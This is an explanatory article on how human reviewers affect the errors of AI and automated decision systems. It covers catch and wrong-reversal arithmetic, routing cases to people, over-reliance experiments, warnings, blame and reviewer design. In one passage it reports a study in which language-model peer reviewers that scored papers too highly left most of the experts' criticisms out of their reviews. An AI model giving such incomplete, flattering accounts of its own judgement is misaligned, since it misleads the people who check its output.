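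A decision can be wrong after review because the reviewer missed the system's error, which happens in e × (1 − c) of all cases, or because she changed a right output, which happens in (1 − e) × f of them. The error rate after review is therefore:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a system's error rate without a reviewer is e. If a reviewer corrects a fraction c of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes a fraction f of the correct ones, she removes e × c from the error rate and adds (1 − e) × f. Review therefore reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f.

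### The same reviewer with a poor system and a good one

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year. All the rates here are invented.

| e | c | f | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 950 | 3,950 |
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,850 | 5,850 |
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 1,000 | 400 | 990 | 1,590 |

In the first row, errors fall by about a fifth. The reviewer in the second row catches as many errors but reverses 3% of the right decisions instead of 1%. Because there are 19 right decisions for every wrong one, the agency ends up with more errors than it would have without her.

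The third row has the reviewer from the first row and a more accurate system. The system makes only 1,000 errors for her to catch, and she can wrongly overturn any of its 99,000 correct decisions, so her review raises the number of errors by 59%. A reviewer who reduces errors in a poor system can therefore add errors to a good one, even if she reviews just as well.

The two effects cancel out when e = f ÷ (c + f). For the reviewer who reverses 1% of right decisions, that is an error rate of 2.4%, and for the one who reverses 3%, it is 7%. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, with a catch rate of 45.5% and a wrong-reversal rate of 17.7%, would reduce errors only for a system that was wrong more than 28% of the time, and few hospitals would buy one. (They were choosing between several neighbouring categories, so some of those reversals were probably small disagreements.)

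An agency should estimate c and f again whenever it updates the system, for example by giving reviewers cases with known answers. Reviewers may trust a better system more, in which case both rates will fall. If they stop overriding it altogether, the error rate returns to e and the agency is paying for reviews that don't change any decisions.

### When a wrongful denial costs more than a wrongful approval

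An error count gives every error the same weight, but wrongly losing a benefit may harm a family much more than paying someone who doesn't qualify harms the agency. Suppose the agency's software denies 20,000 of the 100,000 claims and approves the other 80,000, and that 3,000 of the denials and 2,000 of the approvals are wrong. A wrongful denial costs €4,000 and a wrongful approval €1,000. The reviewer has a catch rate of 40% and a wrong-reversal rate of 3% for both denials and approvals.

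| What she reviews | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals | All errors | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | €14.0 million |
| Every claim | 4,140 | 1,710 | 5,850 | €18.3 million |
| Denials only | 1,800 | 2,510 | 4,310 | €9.7 million |

When the reviewer checks every decision, most of the damage comes from the approvals. Only 2.5% of them are wrong, and each correct one she reverses creates the more expensive kind of error. Of the denials, 15% are wrong, and each correct one she reverses costs €1,000. Reviewing only the denials therefore saves €4.3 million and takes a fifth of the work. For each denied claim, she prevents an expected loss of 0.15 × 0.4 × €4,000 = €240 and causes one of 0.85 × 0.03 × €1,000 = €25.50, so review is worthwhile if it takes less than about €214 of her time per claim.

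The result depends on whose losses the agency counts. If it counts only its own, a wrongful denial costs nothing, and the same calculation favours reviewing only the approvals. A wrongful approval can also hurt the claimant, who may have to repay money she has already spent, so the €1,000 should include that risk.

### Errors that the reviewer shares with the system

A catch rate measured on one mix of errors may not apply to another. In the first example, the reviewer caught 2,000 of 5,000 errors. Suppose those 2,000 came from software that misread accurate records, and the other 3,000 from mistakes in the agency's database. The reviewer reads the same database, so she catches all of the first kind and none of the second.

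The agency then repairs the software, and its error rate falls from 5% to 3%. The reviewer can't see any of the 3,000 remaining errors, so her catch rate is now zero. She still reverses 1% of the 97,000 correct decisions, which adds 970 errors and brings the total to 3,970, compared with 3,950 before the repair. The new error rate is above her break-even point of 2.4%, which makes review look worthwhile, but that point was calculated from her earlier catch rate.

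The agency would do better to drop the review or, preferably, give the reviewer information from outside the database, such as a payslip or a call to the employer. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County had a similar outside source when they listened to the caller.

### Deciding which cases a person should see

So far, the reviewer has seen every case or every denial. But many systems also produce a probability, which shows which cases they are likely to get wrong. A bank uses this information when it sends only cases with middling scores to an officer.

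In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky set out a way to choose the cut-offs. Two of them also ran the experiment with 227 radiologists. Their method applies to yes-or-no questions and needs a calibrated AI. For example, 70% of the statements that a calibrated AI rates as 70% likely to be true are true.

If the AI gives a statement probability x of being true, someone who follows the AI will answer "true" when x is above one half and "false" when it is below. They will be right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. For example, they will be right 90% of the time when x is 90%, and 80% of the time when x is 20%.

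Let V(x) be the share of cases that people get right when they see the AI's probability x and then decide. The organisation should automate the cases where V(x) is below max{x, 1 − x} and give the rest to people.

This is the calculation with e, c and f, done separately at each level of confidence. Where x is 90%, the AI's error rate is 10%, and V(x) is above 90% only if people correct more errors than they add. People who reasoned perfectly would never be less accurate than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. The rule automates cases only because real people reason imperfectly and are sometimes less accurate than the AI.

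### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested their method on statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. Participants saw each statement with the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accurate estimates improved their chances in a $20 lottery.

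In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 Americans checked 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But when the AI gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right half the time. Participants did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse when it was more confident, so the best policy was to give people only the statements in that range.

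In the second stage, in September 2024, new participants worked under five policies, eight statements under each:

| Who decides | What people see from the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Its probability | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the average for the statements they get | 74.7% |
| People | One of three levels, like a traffic light | 72.5% |
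| People | Its probability | 72.3% |
| People | Only the share of all statements that are true | 68.9% |

Agarwal and colleagues had predicted all five figures to within 1.6 percentage points using only the first-stage results. An organisation can therefore estimate V(x) once and compare many policies without trying each one on real people.

When people decided every statement, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, still below the 73.3% the AI achieved alone. The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. Showing people the probability for the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from choosing whether a person or the AI decided each statement, and very little came from people and the AI working on the same one.

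Participants were mainly overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to give the AI's evidence its proper weight would have added only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, judged their own evidence about right but gave too little weight to the AI's. An organisation therefore has to estimate V(x) for its own reviewers rather than use the cut-offs of 33% and 69%. Its reviewers may know far more than people spending 47 seconds on a statement about an unfamiliar subject.

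### What changes when the AI gets better

V(x) describes people, so Agarwal and colleagues could keep it fixed and substitute a newer AI's probabilities. They did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, on a sample of 5,000 statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, seeing the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
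| Best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Having people decide everything would have done slightly better than GPT-4o, but it would do more than three points worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy still gives people about one statement in seven, but its gain over full automation is about 0.4 points, down from about 2.3 with GPT-4o. Most of those statements lie near the edges of the range where people do better than the AI, so people's advantage on them is very small.

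The estimate assumes that people respond to a 90% from the new model as they did to a 90% from the old one, but they might not, particularly if they have used both. Agarwal and colleagues also checked 20 of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol had supposedly got wrong, and found that the answer key was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. The model's true accuracy is therefore probably well above 86.4%, which would leave people even less to add.

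### When the AI's probabilities are wrong

The rule depends on max{x, 1 − x} being the AI's real accuracy. Suppose a benefits agency's AI was calibrated last year, but a change in the law has made its 90% predictions right only 60% of the time. The agency still automates these cases because 90% is above its cut-off. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw a probability of 57% were right about 64% of the time, so reviewers might well do better than the AI here, but they never see the cases. Even if they did, the misleading 90% on the screen would probably pull their answers towards the AI's.

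An organisation can recalibrate the AI's probabilities if it has a sample of cases with both the probability and the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues note that recalibration can also deal with slow changes in the mix of cases. A sudden change will cause harm before the new answers come in. Some answers never come in, because a bank can't observe whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid unless it lends to a few of them anyway.

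Automation still needs some human work to keep it safe. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives how many expert evaluations are enough to support releasing an AI's answers unchecked, and the minimum number that any method needs.

Another weakness of the prediction formula is that it assumes people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which other cases they get. This was roughly true in the experiment, although people who saw no individual probabilities did slightly better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this was because the statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people. Officers who receive only difficult cases might tire sooner or improve with practice, and the formula accounts for neither effect.

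Even a perfectly calibrated AI makes errors in the cases it decides without human review. If it is 95% confident in its decision on each of 10,000 applicants, it will be wrong about 500 of them. The woman whose credit file contained somebody else's debt could easily be one of the 500, because the AI can be just as confident when a record is false as when it is true.

### Experiments that compared people, AI and both together

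The fact-checking result fits a much larger body of research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring each difference in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. If unaided people's scores on a test had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a gain of 6.4 points. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

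The losses were in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. MIT Sloan, where Almaatouq and Malone work, also reports that combining people and AI was more promising when people alone did better than the AI. Both findings are discouraging for an organisation that wants to add a reviewer to an accurate scoring system.

Most of that research involved older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of those results included a test of the AI alone. In these, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, person or AI, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval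 0.18 to 0.52).

Hardly any studies appear in both analyses, so the second is a real replication, though it has weaknesses. Its researchers checked only 30 papers at each step themselves. Comparing the combination with whichever side did better also makes the test a little too hard, because that side may have done better partly by luck. This bias is probably too small to explain the whole gap. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any one workplace.

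Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different parts of a task. They call this analysis exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is consistent with the fact-checking study, where dividing up the statements produced most of the benefit.

The relevant comparison depends on how the agency makes decisions now. If caseworkers decide and the agency is considering giving them a score, the comparison is between caseworkers with the score and caseworkers alone, and it usually favours the score. If software decides and the agency is considering adding a reviewer, the software with a reviewer has to do better than the software alone. Many vendors' studies include only the first comparison.

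### Reasons for a human decision besides accuracy

Someone might want a person to decide even if that person makes more errors than the system. *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), describes several jobs a human may have besides correcting mistakes, including giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, answering for the outcome, and taking over when the system breaks down.

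The last of these does concern errors, but a calculation that uses an average error rate can miss it. Suppose the agency uses the good system above, with an error rate of 1%, to decide 400 cases on each of 250 working days. On 240 normal days, the reviewer adds about 566 more errors than she corrects. On the other ten days, a broken data feed makes half the outputs wrong. She corrects 800 of those 2,000 errors and adds 20, so she reduces the total number of errors for the year. An analyst who noticed the jump in refusals on the first morning and switched the system off would help the agency more.

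Dignity is harder to put into numbers. A commentary in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review each other's work, argues that bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what a prison stay or the loss of a benefit is like. A claimant may value such a hearing even if she loses. The commentary cites *Morgan v. United States*, a Supreme Court case, for the principle that whoever hears the case must also decide it.

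This is a good argument for talking with the person affected, but it doesn't support most of the review that organisations do. An officer who silently reads a file for three minutes hasn't heard anyone, and a caseworker who listens for an hour but can't change the software's answer fails the *Morgan* principle. If an agency adds the reviewer from the third row of the first table for the sake of dignity, it makes 590 more wrong decisions per 100,000, and the people who receive them may not feel they were treated with dignity.

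People may also disagree about whether a decision based on individual circumstances is an error. When Virginia's judges spared young offenders with high risk scores, those decisions belong in f if the only goal is to prevent reoffending, but not all of them do if blame matters too. An organisation has to decide what counts as an error before it measures anything.

The calculation should also account for whether reviewers use their discretion evenly. Virginia's judges did not do so for Black and white defendants. If a reason for leniency is good enough to apply to everyone, such as missed payments during a hospital stay, writing it into the rules may protect more people than relying on each officer to think of it.

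### Who takes the blame

A person who decides can be held accountable for the decision, but she may also be blamed for things she couldn't control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, whereas blaming the operator protects the technology and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

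One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and relied on a tank that stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

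Elish also discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot enough time to take over. The autopilot on that flight handed over control when its speed sensors iced over, so officially only the pilots could have failed. A vendor whose product "only recommends" is protected from blame in much the same way. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who takes the blame for not catching a harmful drug recommended by a medical chatbot.

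Elish relies on a few famous accidents in which the operators did make serious mistakes. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the story became public.

Experiments offer some support for her argument. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, had about 1,800 people in four studies judge errors by a two-member team that processed bank loans. On a 100-point scale, participants assigned a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they had to imagine being the human. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because software can't be held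 accountable. Elish objects to blaming the nearest human when a more distant one had more control.

Fear of blame can also make a reviewer less useful. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in malpractice cases. One case involved a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided against her when the case mentioned no AI, 50% when an AI had missed the bleed too, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to go along with the AI's alarms even when she thinks they are false. If she does, her catch rate for false alarms falls and her patients go through unnecessary tests.

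The penalty can depend on when the radiologist reads the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that in a follow-up with 282 participants, the figure fell from nearly 75% to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Both studies used short written cases, whereas real jurors would hear lawyers and expert witnesses for days.

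One response, proposed in the law review article *Humans Outside the Loop*, is to shift liability from the person in the loop to the people outside it who create AI products. This would put more of the cost on those who can fix the system. It might also weaken the reviewer's reasons to check carefully, though the evidence that accountability makes people check more is thin. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of 274 people supervising a simulated drone, suggests designing oversight so that the person has the knowledge and control that moral responsibility requires. It would then be fair to hold a loan officer responsible for a wrong date of birth in a file she had time to read, and the bank responsible for errors that no officer could have seen.

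### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks the usual policies do harm beyond the individual case. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. Because the policies assume that people can, Green argued, promising human oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable, gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. For example, a legislature that would have rejected a tool as too inaccurate may accept it when promised that a caseworker will always have the final say.

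Under Green's proposal, an agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight will work. The public then reviews this justification through a democratic process, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm without approval.

For a system with a reviewer, the evidence could include estimates of e, c and f from a trial. Robodebt would have struggled to pass the first stage because its only check was a recipient who often didn't respond. It also shows how the second stage could fail, because its Cabinet proposal relied partly on misleading advice from an official. An approval process therefore needs evidence from somebody other than the agency that wants the system.

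Crootof and colleagues agree that humans in the loop often fail, and warn that a careless combination can produce "the worst of both worlds", with human slowness and bias added to a machine's rigidity. But they also see many good uses for a human. They want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of just requiring that a person be present. A regulator would then examine the reviewer's screen, workload and training as closely as the software.

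The two proposals could work together, since an agency could meet Green's test by designing the kind of system that Crootof and colleagues want. They leave open what should happen when the evidence is missing or weak. Green's approach would prevent the agency from using the algorithm, and people would continue to decide as before, making their own errors. In Australia, continuing as before would have been far better than Robodebt. In the mid-Atlantic bail courts, where most judges did worse than the algorithm, it would have protected very few defendants. An agency that has to justify a new system should therefore also measure the error rate of its existing process.

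## Designing a review that can change the outcome

An agency that knows its reviewers' catch rate and wrong-reversal rate can try to improve them by changing which cases reviewers get, what they see, when they see the machine's answer, how long they have, what happens to them if they disagree, and what they find out afterwards. Researchers have tested several of these changes, mostly on students or members of the public doing short tasks. Some of the cheapest and most popular changes had very little effect.

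### Which cases reach a person

In an invented example, a benefits agency's software decides 1,200 cases a day. A proper review takes 12 minutes, and a reviewer has six productive hours a day. Reviewing every case would take 240 hours a day, so the agency would need 40 reviewers working each day, and perhaps 47 on the payroll to cover holidays and sickness.

If an agency's ten reviewers share all 1,200 cases, they have three minutes for each. To give each review 12 minutes, the agency can hire 30 more reviewers, or send only 300 cases to review and admit that the other 900 are fully automated.

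Suppose the software gets 60 of the 1,200 cases wrong, and the agency can identify 300 riskier cases that contain half of those errors. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 40% of the errors in the cases she reviews when she has 12 minutes per case, and 10% when she has three. In both situations, she reverses 1% of the correct decisions.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
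|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| All cases, 12 minutes | 40 | 24 | 11 | 47 |
| All cases, 3 minutes | 10 | 6 | 11 | 65 |
| 300 random cases, 12 minutes | 10 | 6 | 3 | 57 |
| 300 riskier cases, 12 minutes | 10 | 12 | 3 | 51 |

A three-minute review of every case is worse than no review, but with ten reviewers it is the only way the agency can say a person checks every decision. Reviewing just the 300 riskier cases removes about nine errors a day. A full review removes about 13 but needs four times as many reviewers.

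The agency could use the AI's own confidence to choose the 300 cases. In its September 2025 briefing on oversight, the EDPS suggests other criteria for a welfare system, such as income records that conflict with what the claimant declared, or signs of hardship without documents. It also warns that software won't necessarily refer a case it is badly equipped to judge to a reviewer, so developers have to build in a rule for this. The agency should probably also reserve a few of the 300 places for random cases, because any selection rule will miss some cases that need review.

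For the other 900 cases, the agency needs the legal basis, notices and later review that automated decisions require. Checking a sample of these cases afterwards can reveal a faulty rule, but the EDPS points out that the harm may already have happened and that people outside the sample may get no help.

### What the reviewer sees besides the output

Reviewers who see only the model's inputs are unlikely to improve on it, as Sele and Chugunova's experiment showed. The agency can also give them payslips or letters, or let them telephone the claimant. But adding a ten-minute call to every review would reduce the ten reviewers' capacity from 300 cases a day to about 160, so the agency might reserve calls for cases in which the documents conflict.

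A cheaper option is to have the software explain its output, for example with a chart of how much each fact raised or lowered the score. This may not help much. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. If the explanation is "unpaid debt of €3,200, page 4 of the credit file", a loan officer can quickly use the date of birth to check that the debt is the applicant's, but to check "credit history contributed 41% of the score" she would have to rebuild the model.

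An explanation can also make bad advice more convincing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, with help from an AI that was deliberately made wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI, and they found it somewhat more transparent than the others did. People who found the AI more transparent followed it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the result, and people who held either belief more often abandoned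 right answers for the AI's wrong ones.

The randomised part of the study gives much weaker evidence. The correlation between getting explanations and abandoning a right answer was only 0.105, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 200 people. The stronger results come from comparing people who found the AI transparent with people who didn't, and trusting people may be more likely both to find the AI transparent and to abandon a right answer.

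A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together, according to Vicente and Matute (2026) in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, argue that some remedies make over-reliance worse by implying that the AI is better suited to the task than it is. An agency should therefore include explanations that point to evidence reviewers can check, and shouldn't count other explanations as a safeguard.

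### When a language model writes the summary

A caseworker with 12 minutes can't read a 60-page file, so her agency may have a language model summarise it. The summary then limits the evidence she can use to catch an error. If it leaves out a hospital letter, she won't know the letter exists.

Suppose the files contain evidence of the mistake in 70 out of 100 wrong denials, and the summaries include that evidence in only 35. A reviewer who reads only the summaries can catch at most 35 of the errors. If she notices the evidence half the time, her catch rate is 17.5%, compared with 35% if she read the full files with the same care.

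*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) suggests that the missing evidence may not be random. In the study, language models reviewed and scored academic papers. Their reviews did fairly well at covering the strengths that human experts had identified. But when a model had scored a paper too highly, its review covered far fewer of the weaknesses that the experts had raised. A person checking that score against the model's own review would have seen little to contradict it.

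Models can also find what people miss. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) examined how people and models choose studies for literature reviews. In one project, both human screeners overlooked a relevant study that both models identified, and elsewhere a model's reasons led people to change a decision. Neither study tested officials who decide cases from generated summaries, so it is unknown how much the summaries would help or harm their decisions.

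A summary that flows well may also discourage checking, even when it has a gap. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), some readers of research summaries took logical flow as a sign of credibility when they didn't know who had written the text, though this came up in only six comments.

The agency can reduce the risk by having the model write the summary without seeing the recommendation, list the documents it didn't use, and search separately for evidence against the recommended outcome. The agency can also link each statement in the summary to a page of the file, but links help only if the reviewer opens them. In an earlier study, physicians accepted far more wrong advice when a citation seemed to support it. The reviewer should therefore open the original document for whichever fact decides the case.

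### A warning that the AI can be wrong

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments. Participants judged from pictures of tissue samples whether each came from a patient with an invented disease. The correct answer depended only on whether the sample had more dark or light cells. A supposed AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all of the same type. The table gives the share of those ten that participants got wrong.

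| Experiment | Message about the AI | With the message | Without it | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% … are wrong" | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| 1 (same students) | "80% … are correct" | 20% | 29% | Not tested |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The first two experiments made warnings look quite effective. They also suggested that "20% wrong" might work better than "80% correct", although the difference was not statistically significant. In the first experiment, the warnings did not make students less accurate when the AI was right, which is a good sign, but those samples were so easy that there was little accuracy to lose.

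The third experiment repeated the second and showed almost no benefit while the AI was giving advice. It also had the most useful comparison, a group who worked without AI. On the samples where the AI was wrong, warned participants still made eight times as many errors as this group. Over all 60 samples, people without AI made about 1.9 errors each, warned people with AI made about 3.8, and the AI alone would have made ten.

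Lack of awareness doesn't seem to explain this. In the first experiment, students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy put its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, and still followed its advice more than the others. In the third, 85% of the warned participants said they had noticed errors. Participants knew that the AI was sometimes wrong but didn't always act on that knowledge when judging a particular sample.

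A warning about the particular case might help more. Jovchevski and colleagues propose "defeaters", signals that show the user why an output may be unreliable and point her to other evidence. For the loan applicant whose credit file includes somebody else's debt, a defeater could read "date of birth in credit file doesn't match". They recommend such tools for work without tight time limits. If most of the alerts are false, reviewers will probably learn to click past them.

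### Judging before seeing the advice

If the machine's answer anchors a reviewer, she should do better by recording her own judgement before she sees it. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In the third case, a supposed AI contradicted the evidence. About half saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and the rest gave theirs first.

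In the third case, the AI's answer was wrong. Of the people who had not yet seen it, 66% gave the right rating, compared with 37% of those who had. The people who judged first then saw the AI's answer and could confirm or change their rating, and only 43% of them ended up with the right one, compared with 34% of the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, but with about 75 people in each group, its margin of error is roughly 16 points either way. Judging first may therefore still have helped, though the gap between the groups had shrunk from 29 points to 9.

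Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong rating, while 58 gave the right one and 67 chose "medium". More than half of those who rejected the bad advice therefore still didn't reach the right rating. A benefits officer usually has no middle option and must approve or deny.

Seeing the AI's answer first helped participants when that answer was correct. Of those who saw it first, 63% got both of these cases right, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen it. An agency that asks reviewers for a judgement before showing them the advice therefore still needs them to use it afterwards. In an experiment by Green and Chen, cited by Agudo and colleagues, people who predicted defendants' behaviour both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were more accurate than people who saw it first or not at all.

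When the reviewer's first judgement differs from the software's, the agency could send the case to a colleague who hasn't seen either answer, rather than just letting the reviewer revise hers. None of these experiments tested that rule, but it would preserve the good first judgements that Agudo and colleagues' participants abandoned. If recording a judgement adds two minutes to each review, the ten reviewers can handle 257 cases a day instead of 300.

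### Making reviewers stop and think

Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice is one kind of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance of an answer to make people think about it. A system can also make reviewers wait for the advice, request it, or name a reason it might be wrong. In Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants chose healthier replacements for ingredients in pictures of meals. Participants whose system used cognitive forcing followed wrong AI advice less often than those who got the advice with an explanation.

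Participants liked the system less when forced reflection worked, and the benefit went mainly to people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. This is a problem for employers because the reviewers who most need help get the least from it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much interruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

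Forced reflection didn't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* reports that three versions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations in an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. This may be because people can think harder about a meal they can see, but the evidence needed to determine a patient's risk may not be available.

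This suggests checking whether a review feature sends the reviewer to evidence she would have missed. A feature that does can help her reject wrong advice and keep right advice. One that only makes her wait 30 seconds may leave her with the same information, and at 300 cases a day the agency loses 2.5 hours. One that only makes her more suspicious of all the advice can make a good system perform worse.

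### How much time reviewers have

The 12 minutes in the example is an average, and some cases need an hour. The EDPS distinguishes between checking a fact, such as whether a photograph shows a person driving, and judging whether that person is breaking the law, which takes longer. An agency can time a few dozen careful reviews of each type of case, done without a quota, before it decides how many reviewers to employ.

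In four workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave domain experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for borderline grades, or for mistakes they expected from what they had learned about the AI's weaknesses. The workshops recorded these preferences but did not measure which approach found the most errors.

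The agency also needs a rule for days when it is short of reviewers. If two of the ten reviewers are ill, the other eight have time for 240 proper reviews. Without a rule, they will probably try to review all 300 cases, spending under ten minutes on each. The agency can decide in advance that the other 60 cases will wait, although a delay may be as bad as a denial for a claimant with no income.

### Second readers

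Under the "four-eyes principle", a second person also reviews the case. The EDPS describes two versions. In one, the second reviewer checks the first one's decision, which helps with accountability. In the other, both judge the case independently, so the first judgement doesn't influence the second. The EDPS gives no trial results for either version, and the busy co-pilots in Skitka's simulator did no better in pairs than alone.

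The gain from adding a second reader depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose two people independently review each of the 300 riskier cases, each catching 40% of errors and reversing 1% of right decisions. If either can overturn the software, together they catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64% of the errors and reverse about 2% of the right decisions. That leaves about 46 errors a day, compared with 51 for one reader. If both must agree to overturn a decision, they catch only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the errors, leaving about 55 a day. Requiring a supervisor to approve every override works like requiring both readers to agree, so it can undo much of the benefit of review.

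Double reading takes 20 reviewers and does slightly better here than having 40 people read every case once. This assumes the two readers make independent mistakes. If both see the software's answer and the same misleading summary, they will often miss the same errors, and the second reader will add much less. The agency would do better to hide the software's output from one of them. Another way to limit the cost is to reserve second readers for the riskiest scans, as the hospitals in the Swedish screening trial did using a risk score.

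### Authority and protection when reviewers disagree

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but many could hardly use that authority. The EDPS reports that advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

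An organisation can discourage disagreement without banning it. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that if reviewers have to justify their decisions only when they depart from the system's output, disagreeing becomes harder and the output becomes the standard. In the benefits agency, each reviewer does 30 cases a day. If an override needs a five-minute form and an acceptance needs one click, a reviewer who overrides six cases loses half an hour and finishes the day two or three cases behind her colleagues, and her manager may think she is slow.

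The agency can ask reviewers for a short note on which evidence decided the case, whether they accept or reject the system's recommendation, so that neither choice takes more paperwork. The notes also serve as records of independent review, which an employer in Colorado could use to rebut the presumption that a score influenced its decision.

Reviewers also need protection when they override the system in good faith and turn out to be wrong. According to the EDPS, they may keep quiet because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. A manager can judge an override by whether it was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, and judge mistaken acceptances the same way.

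How well people review also seems to depend on what their managers hold them accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which participants made fewer errors of both omission and commission if they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for a different part of the task didn't help. An agency that appraises reviewers on the number of cases they close is therefore unlikely to reduce their errors.

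Authority and protection make overrides more common, but not necessarily better. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied had full authority and used it to make worse decisions than the algorithm. Reviewers may also use their authority to benefit their employer. The EDPS notes that in the Joint Research Centre's experiments on hiring and lending, professionals tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Managers should therefore tell reviewers what the review is for, including which kind of error matters more.

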